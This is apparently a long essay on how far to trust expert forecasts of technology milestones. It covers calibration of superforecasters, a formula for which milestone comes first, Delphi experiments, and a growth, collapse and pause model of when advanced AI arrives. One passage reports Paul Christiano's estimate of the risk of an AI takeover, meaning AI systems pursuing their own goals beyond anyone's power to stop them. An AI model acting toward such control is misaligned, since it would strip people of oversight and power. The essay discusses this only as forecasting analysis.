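Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off than the AI experts on every question. The four results are weaker evidence than they seem because all of them depended on how fast language models improved, so a group that misjudged that would miss all four. Only a handful of AI experts took part, and the two groups were about equally accurate across all the tournament's resolved questions, including those on other subjects. Still, the superforecasters' good record on elections evidently did not carry over to AI.

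Effort did not make the answers consistent either. In a survey after the tournament, participants gave the probability that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year. Superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of this by 2070 and 3% by 2100, while the AI experts gave 15% by 2070 and 5% by 2100. The chance by 2100 can't be lower, since anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The question about 2070 used the phrase "transformative AI" and the other didn't, so the framing effect appears even among people who forecast as a hobby or for a living.

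Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a standing panel that answers new questions every month. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of methods in the field, says the advantage of asking the same people repeatedly is that it shows who changes their mind and when. It lists framing effects, selection bias and anchoring as the limits of ordinary surveys. In the panel's first results, the experts' forecasts were again too slow. Their median forecast for the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems, was a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

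Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, compared its forecasts with events up to October 2026. He found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most and that AI experts had underestimated it less. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined revenue of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd had forecast a best score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. His forecast was higher than most, but the best score had reached 94% by September. He had also given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic growth.

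Todd scored forecasts for the end of 2026 two months before they fell due, which biases the result. A forecast of a rising score can be beaten early, but nobody can show that it was too high until the deadline passes. The same applies to forecasts for 2030, such as the one for LiveCodeBench Pro. Some of the panel's forecasts will probably turn out to have been too optimistic, and the count doesn't include them yet. In mathematics and programming, the early misses are far too large for this bias to reverse the verdict. It could easily matter for robots and everyday services, where several of the 2016 forecasts are overdue.

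## When does relative confidence tell us the order?

AI researchers expected progress in mathematics too late and progress in robotics too soon, so they predicted the wrong order for proving theorems and doing laundry. If they had been too optimistic about both by the same proportion, they would still have predicted the right order, despite missing both dates.

The best argument for trusting relative confidence is that experts may know which of two problems is harder even if they have no idea when the money will come or how long the testing will take. The Space Task Group's 1969 plan got the order right but the dates wrong.

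The argument works only if two milestones share most of their delays, or if their forecast dates are far enough apart that the delays they don't share wouldn't reverse their order. A short formula covers both conditions.

### The chance that one comes first

Suppose, for illustration, that a panel expects milestone A in 20 years and milestone B in 30. Errors in long waits are easier to compare as multiples than as years. If A takes 40 years and B takes 60, both forecasts missed by a factor of two. Logarithms turn equal factors into equal distances, so a simple model treats the logarithm of each wait as a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the logarithm of the median wait. The log spread is the standard deviation of that curve, and about two-thirds of outcomes fall within one standard deviation of the middle.

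A comes first if its wait is the shorter one. The difference between the two log waits is also normal, so

Chance that A comes first = Φ[ (ln *b* − ln *a*) / √(*s*² + *t*² − 2*rst*) ]

Here *a* and *b* are the median waits for A and B, *s* and *t* are their log spreads, and *r* is the correlation between the errors in the two waits, which makes *rst* their covariance. Φ(*x*) is the share of a normal distribution below *x* standard deviations above the mean, so Φ(0) is 50% and Φ(1) is 84%. The top of the fraction measures how far apart the forecasts are, and the bottom measures how much the gap between the waits could vary.

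We can get a first value for the log spread from Gordon and Helmer's ratio of 1.8 between a panellist's 90% wait and even-odds wait. The 90% point of a normal curve lies 1.28 standard deviations above the middle, so the log spread is ln 1.8 / 1.28, or about 0.46. For a 20-year median, that puts two-thirds of outcomes between 13 and 32 years. If the errors are independent, the fraction is 0.405 / 0.65, and A has a 73% chance of coming first.

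If the log spread is 1.2, two-thirds of outcomes lie between 6 and 66 years, and the chance that A comes first falls to 59%. If the spread stays at 0.46 but the errors have a correlation of 0.8, that chance rises to 92%. The last column of the table gives the median B would need for A to have a 90% chance of coming first.

| Log spread of each wait | Correlation of errors | Chance that A comes first | Median B would need |
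|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0 | 73% | 46 years |
| 0.46 | 0.8 | 92% | 29 years |
| 1.2 | 0 | 59% | 176 years |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 70% | 53 years |

The spread therefore matters a great deal, and Gordon and Helmer's figures show that 0.46 is almost certainly too small. A typical panellist who gave an event even odds within 20 years was 90% sure of it within 36. But about a quarter of the panel would put the even-odds year more than 33 years away. This disagreement corresponds to a log spread of about 0.68, larger than the 0.46 that reflects a typical panellist's own uncertainty. A reader who can't tell which expert to believe has to allow for both, which gives a log spread of about 0.82 (the square root of 0.46² + 0.68²) and a 64% chance that A comes first.

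The outcomes suggest an even larger spread. If we use the latest plausible medians, 45% of the twenty RAND milestones had arrived by their median dates and 60% by their 90% dates. If we use the earliest, 25% and 50% had. Fitting a normal curve to the first pair of percentages gives a log spread of about 1.55, and fitting one to the second gives about 0.87. A value of 1.2 is near the middle of that range, though twenty milestones are too few to estimate it precisely.

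In 1964 the panels expected fusion power in 22 years and the IQ-test machine in 26. Fusion had only a 60% chance of coming first even with the small spread that the panellists stated, and 54% with a log spread of 1.2, so the forecasts gave little reason to be confident about the order. The gap between laundry and theorems was far wider. In 2016 the median AI researcher put laundry five or six years away and theorems fifty, which gave laundry a 90% chance of coming first, assuming the same spread of 1.2 and independent errors. It was a surprise that theorems came first, but a list of 32 milestones contains hundreds of pairs, and some reversals with a one-in-ten chance will happen.

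Experts can be surer that one milestone will happen by a given year even though another is more likely to come first. Suppose they give A even odds within 20 years with a log spread of 1.2, and B even odds within 25 years with a log spread of only 0.3. The chance of A within 35 years is then 68%, and the chance of B is 87%, but A still has a 57% chance of coming first. In this model the milestone with the earlier median is always more likely to come first, even if it is less likely to have happened by some later date. A survey that collects only the probability by one year can therefore give the wrong order even if every answer is calibrated.

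### Milestones that never arrive

The normal curve assumes that both milestones eventually arrive. If B is certain to arrive but A has a chance *q* of never arriving, the chance that A comes first is multiplied by 1 − *q*. With *q* at 20%, the 73% in the example falls to 59%, and the 92% for strongly correlated errors falls to 74%. With the wide spread, the chance falls from 59% to 48%, so the milestone with the earlier date is now slightly less likely to come first. In that case, a 16% chance that A never arrives is enough to make the two orders equally likely, compared with 32% for the narrow spread and independent errors.

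If each milestone has an independent 20% chance of never arriving, the effects of those two risks on the order partly cancel. With the narrow spread, A comes first 63% of the time, B comes first 33%, and neither arrives 4%.

Median dates hide this risk, because an answer of "never" affects the median exactly as much as a year just after it. In 1964, the space panel's median date for passenger rockets between distant cities was 2000, and so was the science panel's median for the repair of hereditary defects. But at least a quarter of the space panel's answers on the rockets were "never", while the upper quartile for the gene repairs was 2010. Doctors carried out the first successful repairs around 2000, and no airline flies passengers by rocket. One pair proves little, but the pessimists' answers gave a good reason to expect the gene repairs first.

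### Delays that milestones share

The forecast errors for two milestones will have a correlation as high as 0.8 only if the same things delay both. NASA's shuttle, space station and Mars landing depended on the same budget, and the later plans needed the earlier vehicles, so their errors were strongly correlated. Fusion and gene repair had different funders, laboratories and technical obstacles. A cut in spending on magnets did not slow molecular biology, so it is reasonable to treat their errors as close to independent.

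Forecasters' errors remain somewhat correlated even between distant fields, because forecasters differ in temperament. An optimist who expects fusion early will probably expect gene repair early too, and that shared error cancels when we compare the two dates. This helps more when the same people forecast both milestones than when a space panel dates one and a biology panel the other.

Two milestones that seem to belong to the same field can have little in common. Laundry and theorem proving are both AI milestones, but language models brought theorem proving forward by decades and did much less for robots that handle cloth. The 2016 survey therefore covered at least two fields in the formula's sense.

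Shared delays also don't make the order clear if one milestone is much more sensitive to them. A modest budget cut might add a year to a satellite programme but stop a Moon base altogether. Suppose the errors in A and B are perfectly correlated, but A has a log spread of 1.2 and B of 0.46. Every piece of bad news then delays both milestones, but delays A by a larger factor. A has only a 71% chance of coming first, about the same as with independent errors and the narrow spread.

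Forecast errors for rival technologies can be negatively correlated, because success for one removes the reason to finish the other. Japan's panels found many cases of this in communications. At a correlation of −0.5, the 73% in the example falls to 70%.

The order is certain when one milestone is, by definition, a step towards the other. A Mars base requires a Mars landing, and beating people at every task requires beating them at laundry. The spread and the chance of never arriving don't matter for these pairs, because the later milestone can't happen without the step. A pair is of this kind if a world with the later milestone but not the step would be a contradiction.

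Many steps on the 1964 space list fail that test. Gordon and Helmer's panel expected a two-man, month-long Moon base before a permanent base for ten, and crewed flights past Mars before a landing there. Both sequences make engineering sense, but an agency in a hurry can skip a preparatory step, as NASA did during Apollo.

### Do panels that agree know more?

To use the formula, a reader needs a spread for each milestone. Two clues to the spread are how closely a panel's members agree and how highly they rate their own knowledge. Norman Dalkey, who helped devise the Delphi method at RAND, tested both.

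*The Delphi Method: An Experimental Study of Group Opinion* (Dalkey, 1969) reports experiments conducted in 1968 with students from the University of California, Los Angeles. The students answered almanac questions, such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965, for which they could estimate the answer but did not know it. Dalkey measured a group's error as the absolute value of the natural logarithm of its median answer divided by the true one, so an error of 0.7 means the group was off by about a factor of two.

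The correlation between a group's disagreement on a question and its error was 0.26, which Dalkey thought too low to be interesting. But when he averaged the errors on questions with similar amounts of disagreement, the average rose in a straight line as disagreement increased. So answers were more accurate on average when the group agreed closely, though any one of them could be badly wrong. The errors were also larger than they would have been if the students' guesses had been scattered randomly around the truth. Students in a group tended to err in the same direction, which their level of agreement could not reveal.

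The students rated their confidence or competence on each question from 1 to 5. Dalkey expected the members who rated themselves highest to beat the whole group, but they failed to in every experiment. However, a group's average rating for a question was a good guide to its error on that question, and combining that rating with the spread of the group's answers worked better still. For questions with an average rating of 3 or more, the typical error was about 15% where the answers were closest together, and a factor of 2.6 where their log spread was between 1 and 1.5.

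This result supports using relative confidence, which also compares questions rather than people. The students had a fair idea of which questions they were likely to get wrong, but their ratings did not show which students were the best estimators.

Almanac questions already have answers, so Dalkey and Brown repeated the test on real forecasts. In May 1969 they asked 151 students 40 questions about events no more than about six months ahead, and later found usable answers to 32 of them. The groups' estimates of the winning speed at the Indianapolis 500 were off by about 3%, but their estimates of how long the first American to step onto the Moon would stay outside were typically off by a factor of five.

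Both clues predicted error better on forecasts than on almanac questions. The correlation between disagreement and error was 0.63, against 0.39 for a comparable set of almanac questions. The correlation between the group's self-rating and its error was −0.60, against −0.46, so groups tended to make smaller errors on questions they felt surer about. Together, the two clues accounted for about 45% of the variation in error.

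Feedback between rounds made disagreement a worse guide to error. After the students saw a summary of the group's answers, their answers moved towards each other much faster than towards the truth. On 29 of the 32 forecasts, the ratio of error to disagreement rose, typically by a factor of 1.8. Dalkey had seen the same thing in 1968, when the median pulled students' second answers much more strongly than the truth did. A reader of a Delphi survey should therefore judge disagreement from the first round, before the panel has seen its own median, although the published range usually comes from the last round.

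These findings probably don't carry over to forecasts decades ahead. Dalkey warned against applying them to experts without care, since his subjects were students. People who guess a racing car's speed six months ahead go wrong mainly because they don't know facts that others know, and the guesses of people who know little vary widely. Forecasts of a Moon base made in 1964 went wrong because of budget decisions that nobody had yet made. A whole panel can be equally ignorant of such decisions and still agree closely. The RAND science panel's agreement about weather control was not a useful guide either.

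Self-rating has a further problem in long-range forecasts. Tichy's *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* studied national technology surveys in Germany in 1993 and Austria in 1998. It found self-rating acceptable for choosing experts, but the experts who rated themselves highest tended to be too optimistic. Tichy attributed this to their personal involvement and to their underestimating how hard it is to put a technology into practice and spread it. That bias can change the order of milestones. If the forecasts for fusion come from enthusiasts who work on it, and those for gene repair come from cautious generalists, fusion will look too close relative to gene repair.

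Disagreement is still a useful warning. If experts differ by forty years on a milestone in the first round, the reader should use a wide spread for it, and any predicted order that depends on it is weak, even if the experts agree closely on the other milestone. For example, if A has a median of 20 years and a log spread of 0.46, and B has a median of 30 years and a log spread of 1.2, A has only a 62% chance of coming first. Close agreement is much harder to interpret without knowing why the experts agree.

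### Where the confidence comes from

Experts are sometimes confident about a date because the work is already funded. The 1964 space panel was confident about satellite communications and the Moon landing for this reason, and both arrived close to their forecast dates. In the formula, funded milestones usually have a small spread and almost no chance of never arriving, as long as the money lasts. So it is reasonable to expect a funded milestone to arrive before an unfunded one, such as the same panel's permanent Moon base. But even full funding does not guarantee a small spread, as ITER's delays show.

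Confidence can also come from a measured trend, as it did for Gordon Moore when he forecast the number of components on a chip. The errors of past forecasts based on a trend show how wide the spread should be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, measured such errors for the prices of 53 technologies. They modeled the logarithm of each price as drifting at a steady average rate, with random jolts that add up over time. They then went back to past dates, forecast up to 20 years ahead from a few years of data, and compared the errors with what the model predicted. The two matched well once they allowed for jolts in one year tending to continue into the next. Without that allowance, the model understated the errors by a factor of about two.

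In their model, short records also make forecasts much less reliable. The variance of a forecast *n* years ahead grows roughly in proportion to *n* + *n*²/*m*, where *m* is the number of years of past changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future jolts and the second from error in the estimated trend. For a forecast 20 years ahead, 33 years of data give about 20 + 12 = 32, while five years give 20 + 80 = 100, with four-fifths of the variance coming from error in the trend.

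Farmer and Lafond used the formula above, with independent errors, to estimate when one technology would become cheaper than another. By 2013 solar panels had been getting about 10% cheaper each year, an unusually steady trend with a 33-year record. Against an imaginary rival that cost a third as much and did not get cheaper on average, solar had an even chance of being cheaper after about 11 years. After 20 years its chance was still only about 78%, even if the rival's price never changed.

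Trends are a limited guide to the order of milestones because they can break, as the trend in electricity demand did in the 1970s. They also only cover milestones that are points on a curve, such as a chip with 65,000 components or a particular price per watt. In 1957 nobody had a curve on which "discovers an important theorem" was a point, so progress in computer hardware could not justify any more confidence in Simon's forecast.

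The weakest source of confidence is a sense that a task is easy, which usually means easy for people. The 1964 automation panel expected widespread robot servants, refuse collectors and sewer inspectors before the IQ-test machine. Gordon and Helmer described the progress expected by 2000 as running from "many menial robot services" up to high-IQ machines. In 2016 AI researchers likewise put laundry ahead of theorems, even though over the previous half-century computers had gone from playing draughts to beating the world champions at chess and Go.

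A larger spread does not fix this kind of error, because the medians are systematically wrong. In the example, A was due in 20 years and B in 30. If A is a task that people find easy, and such tasks take two and a half times as long to automate as experts expect, A's true median is 50 years. With the narrow spread, its chance of coming first is then 22%, not 73%. The order flips once the ratio of true to forecast wait is more than 1.5 times as large for A as for B, because B's forecast wait is 1.5 times A's.

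The bias distorts the predicted order less when the tasks are of the same kind, because it lengthens or shortens all their predicted waits. The 2016 researchers correctly ordered poker, essays and theorems, all of which use words or symbols. They misjudged difficulty when they compared mental tasks with physical ones.

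## How should a long-range AI timeline be adjusted?

Putting two milestones in order requires a median and a spread for each. For advanced AI, the forecasts made in 2026 agree on neither.

The latest dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a panel's forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AGI), collected in April and May. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it in 2047.

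Those dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which both groups thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the probability of AGI reaches 50% later, when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5). For the experts, that is roughly 2057.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI models on people's ratings of their answers, is far more alarmed. In November he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in control, and that anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen against the US military. On a podcast the following week, he put the risk over the next year nearer 10% than 1%. He thought superintelligence had roughly a one-in-three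 chance of arriving in that time if developers didn't slow down (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

The third forecast comes from a model. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a company will probably reach the point in 2027 where it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. It also gives a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

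Their biggest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its historical pace, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of that had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their model.

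They fed the new figure into several methods. Extending the recent trend in the quality of AI's research judgement gave a date between July and September 2027. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the old model that matched METR's estimate gave February 2027. These methods share much of their evidence, so they are less independent than they look. The evidence is also hard to check, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if other laboratories' models are included.

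Definitions explain some of the disagreement, since the panel was asked when most of its own members would agree that AGI exists, which could be years after a laboratory has built it. But they can't explain why a curve through the experts' quartiles gives AGI less than a 2% chance by the end of 2029, while Christiano gives a one-in-three chance to something more powerful within a year. Prediction markets and models based on computing power fall in between, with central estimates in the 2030s at the start of 2026, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*.

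### Which past cases are like AI?

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster starts from, and the choice of class can largely determine the forecast. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson treated each year since 1956, when AI became a research field, as a trial that could have produced AGI but did not. To set the chance of success in the first year, he looked at several classes, including ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build.

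In the version he favoured, a first-year chance of 1 in *X* means about a 50% chance of success within *X* years. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success in the next *m* years is then

*m* / (*X* − 1 + *n* + *m*)

With a first-year chance of 1 in 100 and 70 failed years, the chance of success in the next ten years is 10/179, or about 6%. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, it is under 3%. These figures are low for a field whose systems, as Constantin reports, produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month. They are low because the only fact about AI the formula uses is that it hasn't succeeded yet.

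Epoch AI's *grokking semi informative priors* explains that, besides treating each year as a trial, Davidson counted a trial for each 1% rise in the computing power used for the largest AI system, or in total researcher-years. A tenfold rise in computing power makes about 230 such trials, whether it takes three years or thirty. If funding runs out, the trials nearly stop, as they did for Mars landings after 1969. The choice of reference class therefore depends partly on what will happen to funding.

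The case for grouping AI with space and fusion starts with cost. The newest data centres cost as much as a national programme, and investors pay for them well before customers do. The laboratories would have to cut back quickly if investors stopped accepting their losses. Data centres also need land, water and grid connections, so local governments can delay them, and residents worried about their electricity bills press for delays. Many of the forecasters are enthusiasts too. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027". He was raising money to build it, much as NASA's administrators in 1969 were seeking money for the missions they forecast.

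The case for comparing AI with computing rather than spaceflight is that customers pay at each step, whereas NASA had no customers for a partly developed Mars ship. Anthropic's annual revenue has grown about tenfold a year for several years, according to the AI Futures Project, the group behind the November forecast. AI also has measured trends, as computer chips did. Between 2019 and 2025, the length of software task that AI agents could complete half the time doubled about every seven months. In August, the AI Futures Project extended the trends in revenue, task length, and how much AI speeds up programmers to estimate when a company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones. All three gave similar dates.

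The revenue trend is the better evidence, because customers are spending their own money, but it can't continue for long. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed $100 billion a year in July, and at tenfold annual growth that would become $100 trillion in 2029, close to the size of the whole world economy. The AI Futures Project already assumes slower growth, of five- to sevenfold, but that only delays that point by a year or so. Either AI makes the world economy much larger or revenue growth slows before 2030. If growth slows, companies will still have to pay for the data centres they ordered on the assumption that it wouldn't. Nuclear utilities also had customers, but they were left with half-built reactors when demand grew more slowly than planned.

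Computing power is growing faster than nuclear capacity ever did. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) assumes that installed computing power doubles every six months. Growth like that needs a larger share of the world's capital each year, which makes each doubling more vulnerable to a change in investor sentiment than the last.

Two facts fit neither class. First, AI now speeds up the research that produces it, which no Moon rocket did. Computers helped to design better chips, but nobody measured a doubling of the pace. Second, some of the people closest to the technology want to stop because they expect it to succeed. Lifland and colleagues call for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, wants the laboratories to stop improving their training methods until they can protect those methods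 from theft, which he thinks would take months and possibly a year. Opponents of Apollo thought it a waste of money, but hardly any of them feared that it would work.

The computing record seems the better guide to how fast AI will advance while funding continues, at least for tasks done with words and symbols, but the space and fusion record is the better guide to whether funding will continue. A forecast can use both if it treats these as separate questions.

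### Why not just move the date?

Past forecasts don't support the simpler correction of moving every date by the same proportion, because they missed in both directions. Eight of the twenty RAND milestones from 1964 still haven't been reached, decades after the panels were nearly sure they would be, which is a reason to move dates later. In the 2022 survey of AI researchers, nine milestones came early and none late, which is a reason to move them earlier. The 2016 survey gives reasons for both, since AI reached some of its milestones years early and others are overdue.

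The 2022 survey should count for more than the RAND study because it is about AI and the RAND study mostly isn't, which favors earlier dates. Forecasters' later underestimates of progress on mathematics and programming also support earlier dates. But forecasters have been revising their dates ever since, so adjusting their 2026 answers for errors in the 2022 answers would count the same evidence twice. Correcting the 1999 nuclear projections for the errors of the 1970s would have been a similar mistake.

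The revisions haven't all gone in one direction either. *A Visualization of Changing AGI Timelines 2023–2026* shows that named forecasters mostly moved their dates earlier during 2023 and 2024. In 2025 only Benjamin Todd did, and everyone who changed their mind between January and April 2026 moved earlier again. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Lifland's co-authors, once had a median of 2027 for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs, and then moved it later. This spring he moved his date for automated programming from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November he moved earlier again. Always shifting his forecasts in the same direction, whether earlier or later, would have made them worse about half the time.

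Both the RAND panellists and the researchers surveyed in 2022 were much too sure of their forecasts, whether they predicted dates that were too early or too late. The RAND outcomes were far more spread out than the panellists' own ratios implied, and most of the milestones that arrived early in the 2022 survey fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals.

In *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord reaches the same conclusion from the disagreement among today's experts. He argues that someone who adopts a narrow range must think it very unlikely that equally informed people see things more clearly, when that happens about half the time. He also points out that the experts' own ranges are wide. In March, Kokotajlo's median for AI as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030, four years away, but he gave a 10% chance that it would arrive within a year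 and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. These figures give a log spread of about 1.1 on the early side and 1.4 on the late side, close to the 1.2 that the RAND outcomes suggest, though the agreement may be luck. For AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals, Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years.

### Three resource paths

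A resource path is the money, people and political support that a technology receives over time. The planners of 1976 gave a separate fusion date for each budget, which was good practice, but they gave no probabilities for the budgets, so nobody could combine their five dates into one forecast. RAND's weapons experts assumed, without saying so, that somebody would order the work. Ord lists this mistake, forecasting what could happen instead of what will, among the common ones in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, along with assuming that inputs will keep growing at the same rate. In August, the AI Futures Project decided to make its forecasts explicitly conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible. That is honest, but readers must estimate for themselves how likely that pace is.

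The milestone here is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the wait for it is measured from the end of 2026. The numbers below are illustrative, but each has a reason behind it.

On the growth path, spending and computing power keep rising about as fast as suppliers can manage. The November model's even-odds date is about one year away, and the panel's median for its somewhat easier milestone is 24 years away. The midpoint of these two estimates on a logarithmic scale is √(1 × 24), or about 5 years. The log spread is 1.2.

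On the collapse path, investors pull out and computing power grows at a quarter of its present rate. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of task that AI can complete, and finds that if the growth rate of computing power halves, so does the rate of progress. In its main example, a slowdown delays AI that can do month-long tasks from 2029 to 2033. By this rule, a quarter of the growth means four times the wait, so the median is 20 years. The rule assumes that AI can't keep improving its own software at an accelerating rate without more chips. If it can, the wait is much shorter.

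On the pause path, governments and laboratories stop frontier development for ten years, including the growth in chips, and then start again where they left off. The median is 15 years. The clause about chips matters a great deal. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, capability *F* runs from 0, when AI automates programming, to 1, when it surpasses top experts, and it rises at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *θ* e^(*ρF*) √*x*

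where *x* is the computing power spent on research. The constant *ρ* makes research ten times as fast at the top of the scale as at the bottom for the same computing power. *F* takes about 15 months to reach one half and only 3 more to reach 1. Suppose now that everyone stops research for two years at the start while factories go on doubling the stock of chips every six months. When research resumes it has 16 times the chips and runs four times as fast, so the 18-month climb takes between six and seven months. A two-year pause would have bought about one year.

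These probabilities are judgements. Governments cut funding for Mars, the Moon base and American fusion, but chip makers never lost theirs, and AI has customers. A 20% chance of collapse falls between those histories. A pause gets 10%. Christiano's own expectation is the headline of Nichols (2026), *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*. He has also said that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, but he admits that few people share his view. The remaining 70% goes to growth.

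| Path | Probability | Median wait | Arrived by end of 2029 | By end of 2040 | By end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 70% | 5 years | 34% | 80% | 90% |
| Collapse | 20% | 20 years | 6% | 38% | 56% |
| Pause | 10% | 15 years | 0% | 43% | 80% |
| Combined | | 8 years | 25% | 68% | 83% |

Each combined figure is an average weighted by the probabilities. For 2029, it is 0.7 × 34% + 0.2 × 6% + 0.1 × 0% = 25%. The combined median is the end of 2034, and the middle 80% runs from 2028 to 2064.

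A single median of 2034 omits most of the information in the combined forecast. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which he thinks needs about five years to have an effect. The combined forecast gives a 37% chance that the AI arrives before then, though someone planning around 2034 would conclude that there is time to spare. The book may still be worth writing, and Ord, who puts his own chance of being too late at one in five, thinks many such projects are. But the risk of being too late becomes part of the decision.

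Combining the three paths also gives a different forecast from doubling the growth path's wait to correct for space-age forecasters' optimism. Doubling moves the growth path's median to 2036, close to the combined median, but lowers the chance of arrival by 2029 to 16%, compared with 25% in the combined forecast. Doubling treats the risk of losing funding as if it slowed progress in every possible future, including those where funding continues.

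### What a collapse or a pause does to the late tail

Changing the probabilities of the paths shows which paths matter for each question. The rows below list the weights in the order growth, collapse, pause.

| Weights | Arrived by end of 2029 | Median date | Not arrived by end of 2050 | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 / 0 | 34% | 2031 | 10% | 2050 |
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 25% | 2034 | 17% | 2064 |
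| 50 / 20 / 30 | 18% | 2038 | 19% | 2066 |
| 50 / 40 / 10 | 19% | 2037 | 24% | 2079 |

Moving 20 percentage points from growth to an agreed pause makes the median about four years later but barely changes the late end of the forecast, because a pause has a fixed length and progress resumes when it ends. Moving the same 20 points to a collapse delays the median a little less but adds 15 years to the 90% date, because slow growth lengthens every wait and adds the most years to the longest ones. In the 70/20/10 forecast, the collapse path has a fifth of the probability but accounts for half of the chance that the AI has still not arrived by 2050.

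This is roughly what happened to the space and fusion forecasts, where nobody paused the work but funding shrank. The AI Futures Project gives another reason for a long tail of late dates. It expects growth in computing power and research staff to slow over time, so moving a forecast later also widens its range.

The calculation is crude in places. It assumes the collapse and the pause start immediately, but either might come after several more years of growth, and a collapse in 2030 would lower the chance of arrival by 2029 by less than the table shows. Some developers might also ignore a pause. Adding a path for each of these cases would be easy, but someone would have to guess its probability. Three paths are enough to show whether a conclusion depends on the guesses. For instance, the chance of arrival by 2029 stays between 18% and 34% in every row, so a government that would prepare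 for a one-in-six risk doesn't need to settle the argument about funding first.

### The case against wide ranges

Many people who expect advanced AI soon think wide ranges are a way to ignore evidence. METR examined a laboratory from the inside and found research running at twice its old pace. Arguing that nobody can know, because experts in 1964 were wrong about Moon bases, gives an old error more weight than a new measurement. McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, was quoted in 1977 as expecting that AI would take "five to 500 years", a remark Muehlhauser traced. A range that wide is almost impossible to disprove and too vague for a minister to act on.

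An attempt to widen a forecast can end up moving it later, as a case from the AI Futures Project shows. In August, the project's Brendan Halstead thought its model was too confident in giving a 70% chance of automated programming by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He cut these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for unknown problems. Because he only moved probability from the early years to the late ones, this amounted to moving the forecast later. Three months afterward, he and his colleagues were forecasting a harder milestone, the automated researcher, for 2027.

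Widening a forecast properly makes both early and late arrival more likely. With a median wait of five years and the RAND panellists' stated spread of 0.46, the chance of arrival is about 1 in 4,000 within one year and 13% within three. With a spread of 1.2, those chances rise to 9% and 34%. The forecaster with the wider range therefore takes Christiano's three years more seriously. The model that gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up METR reported was, on that evidence, too narrow on the fast side.

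The objection is stronger for someone who already believes the median is very close. With a median of one year, going from the narrow spread to the wide one lowers the chance of arrival within three years from 99% to 82%, which is still high. Anyone defending the 99% would have to explain why their model deserves more trust than the one that November's news overturned.

The method accounts for new evidence through the median of the growth path, without relying on how optimistic anyone was about fusion. A reader persuaded by Lifland and colleagues can set that median at one year instead of five and shorten the other two paths to match. The chance of arrival by the end of 2029 then rises from 25% to 66%, and the chance of no arrival by 2050 drops from 17% to 2%. A reader who can't decide between the two versions, perhaps because so much of METR's evidence is redacted, can weight them equally,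 which gives a 45% chance of arrival by the end of 2029.

Ord thinks many ministers will take a wide range as permission to believe whichever date suits them, and compares them to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in August that he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, though he thought it less likely than not. One commenter on his essay accepted the case for wide ranges but argued that most people should work as if AI were coming soon. The commenter gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years, and reasoned that preparations for an early arrival would mostly still be useful if AI came late, while plans that need fifteen years would be worth little if it came in three. Ord suspects that people already working on AI risk give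 early dates too much weight and neglect slow projects such as founding a research field.
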